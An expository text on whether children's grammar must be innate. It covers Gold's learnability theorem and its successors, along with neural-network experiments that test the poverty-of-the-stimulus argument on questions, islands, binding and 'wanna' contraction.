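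The learner's success may have depended heavily on the list of grammars it was given. The researchers designed the main grammars by hand, used a computer search to improve them, and supplied the word classes. The learner only had to choose among a few finished grammars, at least one of which was already a good grammar of the sentences in question. The list was a near-true class, meaning a small hypothesis class that contains the true rule or one close to it, and choosing within such a class takes little data. A child has to find the grammar as well as recognise it. The result is therefore good evidence that Adam's input favours a hierarchical grammar over the linear ones on the list, but much weaker evidence that a child with no knowledge of syntax could find that grammar.

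Later models have partly closed this gap. One approach gives the learner a minimal programming language in which it can write any grammar, and lets it search for a short program that fits the sentences. These learners have discovered regular, context-free and more complicated grammars without anyone listing them in advance. They still prefer short programs, but this bias is soft and domain-general.

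The strongest remaining argument for Chomsky's restriction comes from other languages. He holds that no human language has rules that count words or pick out the leftmost auxiliary. Counts of what Nina and Adam heard can't confirm or refute this, because an English-speaking child never needs to know it. If children do infer structure from data, they should be able to learn a language with a linear question rule, so the absence of such languages needs another explanation. One possibility is that people use sentences to express meanings, which also have parts within parts.

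## Gold's theorem: learning a language from correct sentences alone

Nina and Adam, like other children, learned English mostly from correct sentences and probably heard few corrections. A child who settles on a rule that is too permissive may therefore never hear anything that contradicts it. In 1967 E. Mark Gold studied mathematically which languages a learner could work out from correct sentences alone, given unlimited time and memory. He found that even some very simple families of languages cannot be learned this way. Many people have taken this result as mathematical support for innate grammar. Johnson (2004) argues in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* that writers on both sides of the dispute have misread the result.

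### The theorem and its proof

Gold treats a language as a set of strings, and the learner knows in advance which languages are candidates. A teacher picks one of them and presents its sentences one at a time, in any order and with any repetitions, as long as every sentence eventually appears. After each sentence, the learner guesses which language the teacher picked. The learner can be any rule that turns the sentences seen so far into a guess.

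A learner identifies a language in the limit if, from some point on, its guess is right and never changes. It identifies a class of languages if it does this for every language in the class, whatever order the teacher presents the sentences in. The learner need not know that it has succeeded, a point the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) makes with William James's phrase "no bell tolls".

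Gold's theorem is that no learner can identify a class that contains every finite language and at least one infinite one. Even the regular languages, which a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise, form such a class.

To see why, take the languages {a}, {a, aa}, {a, aa, aaa} and so on, together with the infinite language of all strings of a's. Suppose a learner can identify every one of them. The teacher starts by repeating "a". Continued forever, this would be a legitimate presentation of {a}, so the learner must eventually guess {a}. Once it does, the teacher switches to repeating "aa". Continued forever, the whole sequence would be a legitimate presentation of {a, aa}, so the learner must eventually guess {a, aa}. The teacher then switches to "aaa", and so on.

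If at some stage the learner never makes the guess the teacher is waiting for, the teacher repeats the same string forever, and the learner has failed on a finite language. Otherwise, the learner keeps changing its guess forever while the teacher presents every string of a's. The language is then the infinite one, and the learner never settles on it. Adding more languages to the class doesn't help, because the learner would still have to identify these. The same trick works with a different infinite language if the teacher introduces its sentences one at a time.

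Any particular learner escapes some of these failures by accepting others:

| What the learner does | What it identifies | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses the smallest language that fits | Every finite language | The infinite language |
| Always guesses the infinite language | The infinite language | Every finite language |
| Guesses the smallest language until it sees a hundred a's in a row, then the infinite one | The infinite language, and finite ones with strings of up to 99 a's | Finite languages with strings of 100 a's or more |

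The difficulty arises when a class contains an endless sequence of languages, each nested inside the next, plus one language that contains exactly the sentences of all the others. The complexity of the individual languages doesn't matter. No single language can be unlearnable in Gold's sense, since a learner that always guesses English identifies English, yet Johnson quotes several authors who thought Gold had shown that languages with elaborate structure, or with relative clauses, are unlearnable. The size of the class doesn't matter in itself either, though it did in the formula for finite classes. A learner can identify any language in an infinite class if no two of them share a sentence, because the first sentence shows which language it is.

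### What corrections would add

Gold also considered a teacher who gives negative evidence by presenting strings and saying whether each one belongs to the language. The learner can then list the candidate languages and always guess the first one that fits everything so far. Every language ahead of the right one either lacks a sentence it should have or has one it shouldn't, and the teacher eventually reveals the mistake. The learner therefore reaches the right language and stays there. Gold proved that a learner with this evidence can identify a class of languages that includes all the regular languages and far more complicated ones.

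The same procedure fails with correct sentences alone if a language that is too large comes earlier in the list than the correct one. A child who starts with the loose rule for question words has the same problem.

The theorem also depends on how much freedom the teacher has. Gold found that if the teacher must produce the sentences by a program of a certain restricted kind, a learner can identify any language that a computer can list. The learner does this by searching for the program that produces the sentences. Johnson sees no interesting psychological reading of this result, but it shows that the order of the sentences can carry information.

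### Restricting the class

In 1980 Dana Angluin found the condition that separates the classes a learner can identify from correct sentences from those it can't. Every language L in the class must have a finite set of sentences T, often called a tell-tale, such that no language L′ in the class satisfies

T ⊆ L′ ⊊ L.

This means that once the learner has seen all of T, no smaller candidate contained in L is still possible. In the example with a's, each finite language can serve as its own tell-tale. The infinite language has no tell-tale, because any finite set of its strings has a longest member, and some finite language contains every string up to that length.

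If every language has a tell-tale, the learner can go down its list and guess the first language that fits all the sentences so far and whose tell-tale has appeared in full. Consider a wrong language ahead of the right one. If it lacks some sentence of the right language, that sentence eventually turns up and eliminates it. If it contains the right language and more besides, its tell-tale can never appear in full, because then the right language would be a smaller candidate containing the whole tell-tale, which the condition forbids. So the learner ends up on the right language. (This assumes that the learner can find the tell-tales, which a computer can't always do.)

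Linguists have proposed classes of this kind. Dupre's *Innateness and Language* describes the principles and parameters theory, in which a child is born knowing what all languages have in common and only has to set a number of switches. One switch determines whether a verb comes before its object, as in English, or after it, as in Japanese. Twenty two-way switches would allow about a million languages, which is a finite class, and every finite class meets Angluin's condition.

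The learner still has to avoid guessing too large a language too early, and there is some evidence that children avoid this. In English, "Ted did not order pasta or sushi" normally means that he ordered neither. Its word-for-word Mandarin equivalent means that he didn't order at least one of them. Whenever the English reading is true, so is the Mandarin one. A child learning English who started with the Mandarin reading would never hear the sentence used in a way that contradicted it, whereas a child learning Mandarin who started with the English reading could discover the mistake by hearing the sentence used when Ted had ordered one of the two. Dupre cites experiments in which children learning Mandarin, Japanese, Russian and Turkish begin with the narrower, English-like reading, which they can't have copied from their parents. On a related question about negation, children learning Korean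 seem to pick a reading at random. Dupre thinks the pattern at least looks specific to language. But starting with the narrowest hypothesis is a sensible policy for any learner without corrections, so the same behaviour could come from a domain-general bias.

### Random sentences and a prior

The teacher in Gold's proof watches the learner and withholds sentences for as long as it takes to mislead it, which parents don't do. Horning's Stanford doctoral thesis, *A Study of Grammatical Inference* (1969), replaces the teacher with a random source that draws each sentence independently, using each rule of the grammar with a fixed probability. The learner starts with a prior over the candidate grammars.

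Horning's procedure scores a grammar by multiplying its prior by the probability that it would produce the sample, the same product that Perfors and colleagues later used on Adam's data. There are infinitely many grammars, but the learner needs to score only finitely many. It goes down the list until it finds one that can produce the sample, and computes that grammar's score. A grammar's score can't exceed its prior, so the learner can ignore every grammar whose prior is below the score it just computed. That excludes all but finitely many grammars.

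Horning proved that the probability of this procedure guessing anything but the best grammar falls towards zero as the sample grows. He defined the best grammar as the one with the highest prior among those that produce the same sentences with the same probabilities as the source. A badly chosen prior only delays success, as long as it gives the right grammar a probability above zero.

The strings of a's show how randomness helps. Suppose each finite language produces all its strings equally often, and the infinite language produces a string of k a's with probability 1/2^k. The learner hears twenty sentences containing forty a's in all, and the longest has six. The infinite language gives this sequence a probability of 1/2^40, or 1/4^20. The six-string language gives it a probability of 1/6^20, about 3,300 times lower. Smaller languages can't produce the sample, and larger finite ones fit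 it worse. A learner whose prior doesn't strongly favour the six-string language will therefore choose the infinite one. If the twenty sentences had instead been seven "a", seven "aa" and six "aaa", the language {a, aa, aaa} would have fitted about 160 times better than the infinite one. The teacher can no longer rely on repeating "a" until the learner settles on {a}, because the infinite language would produce the sentence "a" a hundred times in a row only about once in 10^30 attempts.

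Sentences that fail to turn up thus serve as negative evidence. The philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that children learn this way, by predicting what adults will say and noticing when the prediction fails. Johnson objects that Gold's theorem covers every learner, including one that does this. The objection holds for Gold's teacher, who can hold back any sentence for as long as necessary, but not if sentences come from a source like Horning's.

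Horning called independent draws "the really strong condition" among his assumptions. He thought that photographs of particle tracks almost certainly met it and that speech might come close. Real conversation doesn't meet it, since what a parent says depends on what the child has just said. Horning also restricted himself to certain context-free grammars, which he doubted were adequate for natural languages, and his search through all the likely grammars is impractical for anything as large as English. Still, he showed that a learner with a soft, very general preference can, in principle, learn a class of languages without corrections even though Gold's theorem rules that class out.

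### Producing sentences without finding the grammar

In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) kept Gold's hostile teacher but asked less of the learner. After each example, it only has to produce a new sentence. It succeeds if, from some point on, every sentence it produces is correct and hasn't yet appeared among the examples. The languages must all be infinite, because the learner would run out of new sentences in a finite one. This excludes {a}, {a, aa} and so on.

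One of their examples uses integers in place of sentences. Each candidate language is a sequence of evenly spaced integers that either starts at some number and goes up forever or runs forever in both directions. No learner can identify every language in this class. The teacher can present 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "everything from 0 up", then add −1 and continue upwards until it guesses "everything from −1 up", and repeat this forever, so the learner never settles on a guess. Yet a learner that has seen 5 and 8 can safely name 11, 14 and 17 as members of the language, because every candidate that contains 5 and 8 also contains them.

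Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation is possible for any list of infinite languages, even an endless one. Their learner looks for what they call critical languages. A language is critical if it fits the examples so far and is contained in every earlier language on the list that also fits them. The proof has three steps:

1. The true language eventually becomes critical and stays so. Each earlier language that lacks part of it is eliminated when a missing sentence turns up, and the earlier ones that survive all contain it.
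2. Critical languages are nested, so any that come later on the list than the true language lie inside it.
3. At step t, the learner examines the first t languages, picks the last critical one and produces a new sentence from it. Once t is large enough, this language is either the true one or a part of it, so the sentence is correct.

The learner never finds out which critical language is the true one. It avoids incorrect sentences by moving to smaller and smaller languages, so it may end up producing sentences from an ever smaller part of the true language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether this loss of breadth is unavoidable. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that it is for a large family of language models. A model in this family that must produce only correct sentences and also cover the whole language faces the same obstacle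 Gold found. Others have relaxed the requirement, and *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (2026) studies learners that may keep making mistakes forever, judged on how much they get right and how much of the language they cover.

The generation theorem still requires that the candidate languages can be put in a list. It doesn't cover the collection of all infinite sets of strings, which can't be listed. If every such set were a candidate, a teacher could defeat any learner by permanently leaving out each new string the learner produced. *Characterizing Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) gives an exact condition for when generation is possible, whether or not the candidates can be listed. Limited memory can also be an obstacle. According to *GenLimitLib* (2026), which describes a library of formal proofs in this field, *On Language Generation in the Limit with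 Bounded Memory* (2026) gives a set of three languages that defeats a learner that proposes a language at each step and remembers only its last proposal.

The result for generation weakens the intuition that a learner must know the grammar before it can say anything new. But children learn to do more than produce new sentences. English speakers can also recognise that a sentence is wrong and understand sentences they would never have produced, and a learner that has narrowed its output to a small part of the language might do neither.

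### Does the theorem show that grammar is innate?

In Johnson's reconstruction, the argument for innate grammar starts from Gold's theorem, which implies that a general-purpose learner would fail because it places no substantial limits on the languages it considers. Children succeed without corrections, so they must limit the languages they consider. These limits are specific to language, and they are too complicated and appear too early to have been learned, so they must be innate.

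The argument is weak because it assumes that only a learner with special knowledge of language has limits. All three learners in the table have limits, and none knows anything about grammar. The theorem applies to every possible learner, so even a learner with very general methods can identify some classes of languages and not others. Showing that children couldn't identify every conceivable language therefore wouldn't show whether they have an innate grammar or general learning abilities. As Johnson points out, innateness isn't part of Gold's model either.

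A more informative claim would be that children's limits happen to suit the languages people actually speak. But languages may have adapted to children, since languages that were hard for children to learn would have changed or died out. Dupre replies that this takes many generations, whereas Nicaraguan Sign Language, which developed recently from the home-made signs of deaf children, already has the characteristic features of older languages. This is evidence that learners contribute something, though the contribution may or may not be specific to language.

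Johnson's main objection is that identification in the limit is a poor model of learning a first language. It is too strict because the learner must succeed with any order of sentences and arrive at exactly the right language, while a child may end up with a slightly different one. It is also too lenient because it sets no deadline, while one estimate that Johnson cites has children acquiring their language after about 4.3 million sentences. No learner could be sure of meeting a fixed deadline, even with only two candidate languages, if those languages share enough sentences, because the teacher could present only shared sentences until the deadline had passed. Johnson compares Gold's theorem to Gödel's proof that no calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic, which is correct but has never caused a problem for actual calculators.

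### How this differs from the poverty of the stimulus

Gold's learner does not have a poor stimulus, because it eventually hears every sentence of the language, including the deciding questions that are so rare in the Nina and Adam recordings. If the linear rule and the structural rule for English questions were the only candidates, it would eventually find the right one, though the teacher could delay the deciding questions for any finite time. It fails on other classes of languages because too many languages remain possible however much it has heard. The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument concerns particular rules and the limited speech that children hear, so its premises have to be checked against recordings and experiments and cannot be established by a theorem.

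Gold's theorem and the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument are easy to confuse because a third argument, which linguists call the logical problem of language acquisition, shares features of both. Like Gold's theorem, it starts from the lack of corrections, but it concerns particular rules. English speakers turn "Selim will sell his car" into "What will Selim sell?", yet they know that "Selim will sell his car and his bike" can't become "What will Selim sell and his bike?" Dupre argues that children can't have learned this from corrections, and that similar restrictions appear in every language linguists have examined.

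Gold's theorem does not apply to this case if the only candidates are English and a looser English that allows the bad question. A learner can guess the stricter language and switch if someone ever asks such a question. This does not explain why children would start with the stricter language, when the other questions they hear seem to support the looser one. They may know some grammar innately, or they may notice, as Horning's learner would, that adults never ask questions of this kind.

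## Neural networks trained on as much text as a child hears

Counting the deciding questions in the Nina and Adam recordings can't show how much a learner could work out from all the other sentences. To find out, researchers can build a learner with no built-in grammar, give it about as many words as a child hears, and test what it has learned. They usually use a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text. Its weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, start out random, and training repeatedly adjusts them to make the right words more likely. The network is given no information about phrases, clauses or auxiliaries.

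A trained network of this kind, called a language model, assigns a probability to any sentence. Researchers can therefore test it with minimal pairs, which are pairs of very similar sentences where only one is grammatical. The network gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

The network stands in for Chomsky's competent scientist, a learner with good general methods and no special knowledge of language. If it learns the right rule from as much text as a child hears, the text contained enough evidence for that rule. A failure is harder to interpret, because the text may have lacked the evidence or the network may have been unable to use it.

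Estimates of the number of words a child hears by age five range from 6 million to 60 million. A common source of text on this scale is BabyLM, a competition begun in 2023 in which entrants train language models on collections of 10 million or 100 million words.

### Turning statements into questions

Some early experiments used small invented languages, which let researchers control exactly what evidence a network received. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, generated 120,000 training examples from a fragment of English with 66 words. Each example had a statement and a marker for whether the network should repeat it or turn it into a question. Some statements had a relative clause inside the subject, such as "My walrus that will eat can giggle", but the networks only ever had to repeat these. Every training question therefore fitted both the linear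 rule, which moves the first auxiliary, and the structural rule, which moves the main clause's auxiliary.

McCoy and colleagues then had the networks produce the missing questions. They looked only at the first word, because the networks often garbled the rest. "Can" indicated the structural rule and "will" the linear one. Even the best design got only about 13 per cent of whole questions exactly right.

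McCoy and colleagues tried six network designs, each from 100 random starting points. Only one design showed a strong preference for the structural rule, but all six moved towards it when auxiliaries agreed with their subjects ("the walrus does", "the walruses do"), which gives the learner another clue about phrases. The starting point also mattered a great deal. In another design, most networks used the linear rule, but one followed the structural rule almost perfectly. They suggested that clues in the language, combined with the incidental biases of a network's design, might be enough to learn the structural rule without a built-in constraint.

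Their next study, *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020), made this less likely. It added a task in which networks put past-tense sentences into the present. "My zebra by the yaks swam" becomes "My zebra by the yaks swims" if the verb agrees with its subject, and "My zebra by the yaks swim" if it agrees with the nearest noun. The training sentences again fitted both rules. Two designs had preferred the structural rule for questions, but on the new task every design that read sentences word by word nearly always made the verb agree with the nearest noun. The two designs' success with questions therefore didn't come from a general preference for structure. Some of it came from engineering details with no obvious connection to grammar. For example, limiting the values in one design's memory to between −1 and 1 raised its share of structural answers from 5 to 43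 per cent.

One design did follow the structural rule on both tasks, scoring 99 and 94 per cent. It combined words into phrases by following a tree diagram of the sentence's grammar, and it produced its output the same way. McCoy and colleagues supplied the correct trees. When they substituted trees that ignored the grammar, the scores fell to 5 and 7 per cent. When they gave an ordinary network the correct structure as brackets in the text, it scored 35 and 0 per cent.

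The tree network's bias was only a preference, because it learned the linear rule just as well when the training questions clearly followed it. But it started with a correct analysis of every sentence, which is much of what a child learning syntax has to work out.

### Training on speech to children

Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023), in *How poor is the stimulus?*, instead used real speech, the 9.6 million words that adults said in the North American recordings in the CHILDES archive. They trained two kinds of network. An LSTM reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary of fixed size, while a transformer, the design behind today's large language models, can look back directly at any earlier word. Both kinds predicted new speech from the recordings better than a program that counts five-word sequences, and both did well on many other rules of grammar.

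To test the question rule, Yedetore and colleagues gave the networks six candidate questions for each statement. For "The dog who has seen a boy did try", the correct question is "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?", which the networks chose second least often. They most often chose "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", which differs only in its first word and is grammatical until its last. Two of the six candidates could come from a rule that refers only to structure, and the networks chose one of those two about 26 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance.

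A test on single questions doesn't show whether a network can connect a question to its statement, so Yedetore and colleagues also trained networks on 10,870 statements paired with questions that adults had asked. On new questions of the same everyday kind, the networks picked the right first word nearly every time. But on statements such as "A boy who is playing can try", they followed the linear rule more often than the structural one. Their choice also depended on the particular words, since with some pairs of auxiliaries they usually put the same one first wherever it stood in the statement.

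These results are also relevant to Perfors and colleagues' idea that evidence from the rest of the language can show which rule forms questions. Some of the networks trained on the whole collection of speech before they practised questions. This made the LSTMs slightly more likely to use the structural rule and the transformers less likely. Perfors and colleagues' learner compared complete grammars, but nothing in these networks requires a single grammar to produce both questions and other sentences.

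Yedetore and colleagues conclude that capturing the statistical patterns of speech to children isn't enough to make a learner generalise as children do. Either some general-purpose learners can do it but LSTMs and transformers can't, or only learners with a bias towards hierarchical structure can. They lean towards the second view because LSTMs and transformers were the best general-purpose learners of language available. That is reasonable, but two designs and one way of training them are a small sample.

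### PoSH-Bench

Researchers have since improved networks' performance on questions by training them for much longer, giving them information about meaning or including more complex sentences. But most of this work used invented languages, as Yang, Bisazza and colleagues point out in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026). They built a set of tests called PoSH-Bench, which covers four rules that linguists have often used in poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments:

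- **Questions.** "Will the man who did read the book leave?" is correct, and "Did the man who read the book will leave?" is not.
- **Islands**, which are phrases that a question word cannot be moved out of. "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" is fine. "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" isn't, because "who" has come out of the phrase that begins with "after".
- **Binding**, the rule about what words like "herself" can refer to. In "The boy said the girl likes herself", the word must refer to the girl, so "himself" would be wrong.
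- **"Wanna".** English speakers can shorten "Who do you want to kiss?" to "Who do you wanna kiss?" They can't shorten "Who do you want to laugh?" in the same way, because there "who" is the person laughing.

Yang and colleagues divided these into nine subcategories and used templates to write 500 minimal pairs for each. They trained networks on collections of 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. In the three smaller collections, about three quarters of the text is transcribed speech, including speech to children, film subtitles and adult conversation. The rest is simple stories, books and Simple English Wikipedia. They based the largest collection on BabyLM's.

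For the three smaller sizes, Yang and colleagues made one version without direct positive evidence and another that kept it. They could identify and remove such evidence only for questions and binding. They cut every question with a relative clause inside its subject and, for binding, every sentence with at least two nouns or pronouns before a word like "herself". They deliberately cut too much rather than too little. The question filter removed 0.22 per cent of sentences, about seven times the share of deciding questions that Legate and Yang found in the Nina recordings. Yang and colleagues then checked 1,000 of the remaining candidate sentences for each rule and found no deciding questions and six deciding sentences for binding. The island and "wanna" scores come from text with nothing about those rules removed.

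They compared transformers and LSTMs with a statistical baseline that predicts each word from the four before it, using counts of word sequences up to five words long. This baseline cannot represent phrases or clauses. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model got right. The 10-million-word text had the direct evidence removed, and the 100-million-word text was unfiltered.

| | Transformer, 10m words | LSTM, 10m words | Five-word baseline, 10m words | Transformer, 100m words | Five-word baseline, 100m words |
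|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68.2 | 74.7 | 58.3 | 81.5 | 63.9 |
| Questions | 55.7 | 53.4 | 60.7 | 51.9 | 57.5 |
| Binding | 52.8 | 49.8 | 45.3 | 73.1 | 43.4 |
| "Wanna" | 77.7 | 65.3 | 77.4 | 92.1 | 73.6 |

### What counts as better than chance

Yang and colleagues emphasise that all four of the transformer's scores at 10 million words are significantly above chance. They take this as evidence that networks can learn structural rules from indirect evidence in a modest amount of text. But scoring above chance isn't enough, because a baseline that can't represent structure does so too. The baseline did better than the transformer on questions and equally well on "wanna", so neither of those two transformer scores is evidence that it learned a structural rule. Reali and Christiansen's word-pair model had the same problem twenty years earlier.

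The "wanna" test is particularly easy to pass for the wrong reason, because the two sentences in a pair differ only in the question word, as in "When do you wanna laugh?" and "Who do you wanna laugh?". The result can therefore depend on which question word is more common in that position, and the baseline's scores suggest that it does. Trained on 50 million words, the baseline scored 74.6 per cent on "wanna" with the direct evidence for questions and binding removed and 5.8 per cent with it kept, although the two texts were nearly identical. Transformers trained on 10 million words of Wikipedia, where people rarely write "wanna", scored only 25.6 per cent.

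The transformer's ten-point lead over the baseline on islands is better evidence, though the lead varies by type of island. On sentences like "What did the girl see whether he likes?", the transformer scored 93.7 per cent and the baseline 76.8. On phrases that begin with words like "after", the two were about equal, at 73.5 and 72.4. On relative clauses, as in "What did Ruth who helped like the girl?", the transformer scored 37.4 per cent, so it usually preferred the ungrammatical sentence.

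Binding scores improved most with more text. At 50 million words without direct evidence, the transformer scored 79.9 per cent on sentences like "The boy said the girl likes herself", against 35.8 for the baseline. But a learner could get this sentence right by matching "herself" to the nearest noun. In the other binding subcategory, the nearest noun is sometimes the wrong one, as in "The woman said that the man who helped the girl hurt himself". The transformer scored 50.3 per cent there, and 55.1 with 100 million words. As with yes/no questions, it seems to rely mostly on a rule based on word order.

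Putting the direct evidence back made little consistent difference. On questions, the transformer scored 55.7 per cent without it and 55.0 with it at 10 million words, and 53.8 without it and 54.1 with it at 50 million. Because the transformers hadn't learned the question rule in either condition, the comparison shows only that they couldn't use the evidence when they had it, not that the deciding sentences are unnecessary. Yang and colleagues suggest that removing these complex sentences may even have made the remaining text easier to learn from.

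Child-like text gave better results overall, but transformers trained on Wikipedia did better on questions, scoring 60.4 per cent against 51.9 at 100 million words. Wikipedia's sentences are about three times as long on average, and more of them have the complex structure that the rule concerns.

### Comparing the networks with children

Yang and colleagues collected children's scores from earlier experiments. The table shows them beside the scores of the transformer, again trained on either 10 million words without direct evidence or 100 million words of unfiltered text.

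| | Younger children | Older children | Transformer, 10m words | Transformer, 100m words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands: phrases with "after" etc. | 67% (age 3) | 78% (age 4) | 73.5% | 94.3% |
| Islands: relative clauses | 55.3% (3 to 4) | 92.5% (4 to 5) | 37.4% | 65.4% |
| Questions | 38% (3 years 2 months to 4 years 7 months) | 80% (4 years 7 months to 5 years 11 months) | 55.7% | 51.9% |
| Binding | 57.5% (4 to 4½) | 89.4% (6 to 6½) | 52.8% | 73.1% |

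The percentages aren't directly comparable, as Yang and colleagues say. The children in Crain and Nakayama's experiment had to produce whole questions, so the younger group's 38 per cent is a greater achievement than the transformer's 55.7 per cent on a choice between two. None of the children's mistakes followed the linear rule. The trends are more informative. Children went from about half right to about 90 per cent on binding and relative-clause islands within about two years, while the transformer was still far below 90 per cent after ten times as much text. It didn't improve at all on questions.

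Transformers do better with much more text. GPT-2, a 2019 model with the same design as one of Yang and colleagues' transformers, was trained on 40 gigabytes of text and scored 78.7 per cent on questions and 95.1 per cent on islands. GPT-5.4, a far larger model that was asked to pick the grammatical sentence, scored over 90 per cent in all nine subcategories. So a transformer can learn the rules, but it needs much more text than a child does.

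### Adding a bias

If the trouble is that transformers have the wrong biases, supplying better ones should help. Yang and colleagues tried three on the 10-million-word text without direct evidence:

- They first trained a network briefly on strings of nested brackets, so that it would have some practice with hierarchical patterns before it saw English. This is a mild form of installing a prior through earlier training.
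- They trained a network to give more weight to words that were close together in a diagram of the sentence's grammar. An existing parser supplied the diagrams, so this network received information about English syntax that no child gets.
- They made a network favour recent words and relaxed the restriction with each pass through the text, until by the tenth pass it had almost disappeared. This imitates a theory that children learn grammar well partly because their limited memory makes them concentrate on short stretches of speech.

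On three general tests of English grammar, the network with the sentence diagrams scored highest, followed by the one with the recency restriction. On PoSH-Bench, the gains were much smaller and less consistent. The sentence diagrams helped with questions and binding but not with islands. Scores on islands improved when Yang and colleagues combined the bracket training with the recency restriction.

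General tests of grammar cover many rules, most of which have plenty of examples in ordinary text, so a bias that helps a network use those examples will raise its average score. To learn a rule from very few examples, a network needs a bias that favors that rule in particular. McCoy and colleagues' trees provided such a bias because they determined how the network combined words. In the network with the sentence diagrams, the grammar only influenced how much attention each word received. Yang and colleagues tried one version of each bias with fixed settings and say that other versions might work better, so their results count against these versions but don't rule out other biases of the same general kind.

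### The dispute over islands

Linguists have long thought that knowledge of syntactic islands may be innate, because islands look arbitrary, occur in many languages, and are rarely something parents tell children about. Wilcox, Futrell and Levy (2022), in *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability*, argue that neural networks learn them anyway.

Their method tests whether a network has learned that a question word at the front of a clause, called a filler, needs a gap later on, where the thing it refers to would normally be. "I know what the lion devoured yesterday" has a filler ("what") and a gap after "devoured". "I know that the lion devoured yesterday" is ungrammatical because it has a gap but no filler, and "I know what the lion devoured the gazelle yesterday" is ungrammatical because it has a filler but no gap. A network that has learned this should give "yesterday"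 a higher probability after "what the lion devoured" than after "that the lion devoured", and "the gazelle" a lower one.

Wilcox and colleagues measure surprise as

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | the words before it).

If a gap is twice as probable after "what" as after "that", its surprisal is one bit lower after "what". Inside an island this difference should disappear, because a filler outside the island can't belong with a gap inside it. Wilcox and colleagues tested seven kinds of island on two LSTMs and two transformers. They conclude that the networks learned the link between fillers and gaps and many of the island constraints, and that the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument therefore fails for this part of grammar.

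A learner's success counts against innate grammar only if the learner has no grammar built in. Wilcox and colleagues point out that people have used the same kinds of network on handwriting and protein structures, and that the networks' weights start out random. They contrast these networks with an earlier model by Pearl and Jon Sprouse that learned islands from speech to children. That model recorded which phrases each gap sat inside, broke that list into overlapping groups of three, and treated a gap as unlikely if its groups were rare. The method works, but its learner must already be able to divide sentences into phrases, an ability a network doesn't need at the start.

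Lan, Chemla and Katzir, in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, reply that the tests were too easy, because a speaker's knowledge of islands includes their exceptions. A gap inside an island can become acceptable if there is another gap elsewhere. "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon" is ungrammatical, but "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon" is fine, though hard to follow. It means that John's talking to a certain person will annoy that same person. Linguists call the gap after "talking to" a parasitic gap. Similarly, "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy you soon" is bad, while "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon" is good. This is across-the-board movement, in which the question word has moved out of both phrases joined by "and".

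Lan and colleagues tested seven models on thousands of such pairs, checking whether each model gave the grammatical continuation ("soon") a higher probability than the ungrammatical one ("you"). GPT-3, whose training text amounts to about 10,000 years of listening, got 40.9 per cent of the parasitic gaps and 71.6 per cent of the across-the-board sentences right. No other model exceeded 18.1 per cent on the first or 30.1 per cent on the second.

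A model might fail this test just because "you" is a very common word after "annoy". So Lan and colleagues also checked whether a filler earlier in the sentence increased the model's relative preference for a gap. On this easier test, GPT-3 and another very large model did well. GPT-2 stayed below 80 per cent, and the models with less training text scored much lower.

They then took a transformer trained on English Wikipedia (about 90 million words and punctuation marks) and retrained it on the same text plus 200 sentences made from templates. These included simple parasitic gaps ("I know who John's attitude towards upset yesterday") and across-the-board sentences.

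| | Original text | Enriched text |
|---|---|---|
| Parasitic gaps, direct choice | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Parasitic gaps, easier test | 14.4% | 65.5% |
| Across-the-board movement, direct choice | 13.7% | 35.8% |
| Across-the-board movement, easier test | 56.7% | 97.2% |

Lan and colleagues tentatively conclude that the network failed at first because the text had too few examples, which supports the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. The network improved a lot after only a few sentences were added, so its design didn't prevent it from learning something about these constructions. But even then it chose the ungrammatical continuation most of the time. The added sentences also shared their opening words and some of their vocabulary with the tests, so it's hard to tell how much of the gain came from learning grammar. Lan and colleagues trained the enriched network only once, and McCoy's results show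 how much a network's random starting point can matter.

### A poor stimulus or a poor learner

If a network improves when examples of a construction are added to its training text, that shows direct evidence helps, but not that the original text lacked indirect evidence. A better learner might have found some that this network missed. Lan and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that engineers developed these networks largely to work well on language, so any bias the networks have is more likely to help with grammar than to hinder it.

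That may be true of their eventual performance, but engineers have mostly cared about how well networks do after billions of words. A design can be excellent with that much text and still learn slowly from 10 million words. For example, on the questions in PoSH-Bench, GPT-2 scored 78.7 per cent after the equivalent of about 730 years of listening, but the same design scored close to chance after 100 million words.

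Some failures can't be explained by a shortage of text. In *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025), Ziv, Lan and colleagues tested eight models on another rule. English speakers can say "Who did you say loves Sue?" but not "Who did you say that loves Sue?" Children hear very little direct evidence of this rule. In 11,308 utterances to children that researchers had analysed, only two questions had a question word moved out of a clause beginning with "that", and in neither was it the subject. The models, two of them trained on BabyLM text, scored around chance, and so did Llama 3.2, which had trained on about nine trillion words and word pieces. Ziv and colleagues equate that to more than 800,000 years of listening. If a model still fails after that much text, the most likely causes are the network and the test, and its failure is little evidence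 about what children hear.

Ziv and colleagues object more generally to using networks as stand-ins. They reject the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi's 2023 argument that language models are themselves good theories of human language, partly because it's unclear whether such models can distinguish ungrammatical sentences from unlikely ones. If the models aren't good theories, a network's success or failure matters only if it predicts what some more plausible learner would do. Researchers who use networks this way seldom say what that learner is. They also tend to call it unbiased, but any learner that generalises has biases. McCoy and colleagues' networks had no grammar built in, yet they preferred different rules because of details that have little to do with grammar, such as the range of values in their memory.

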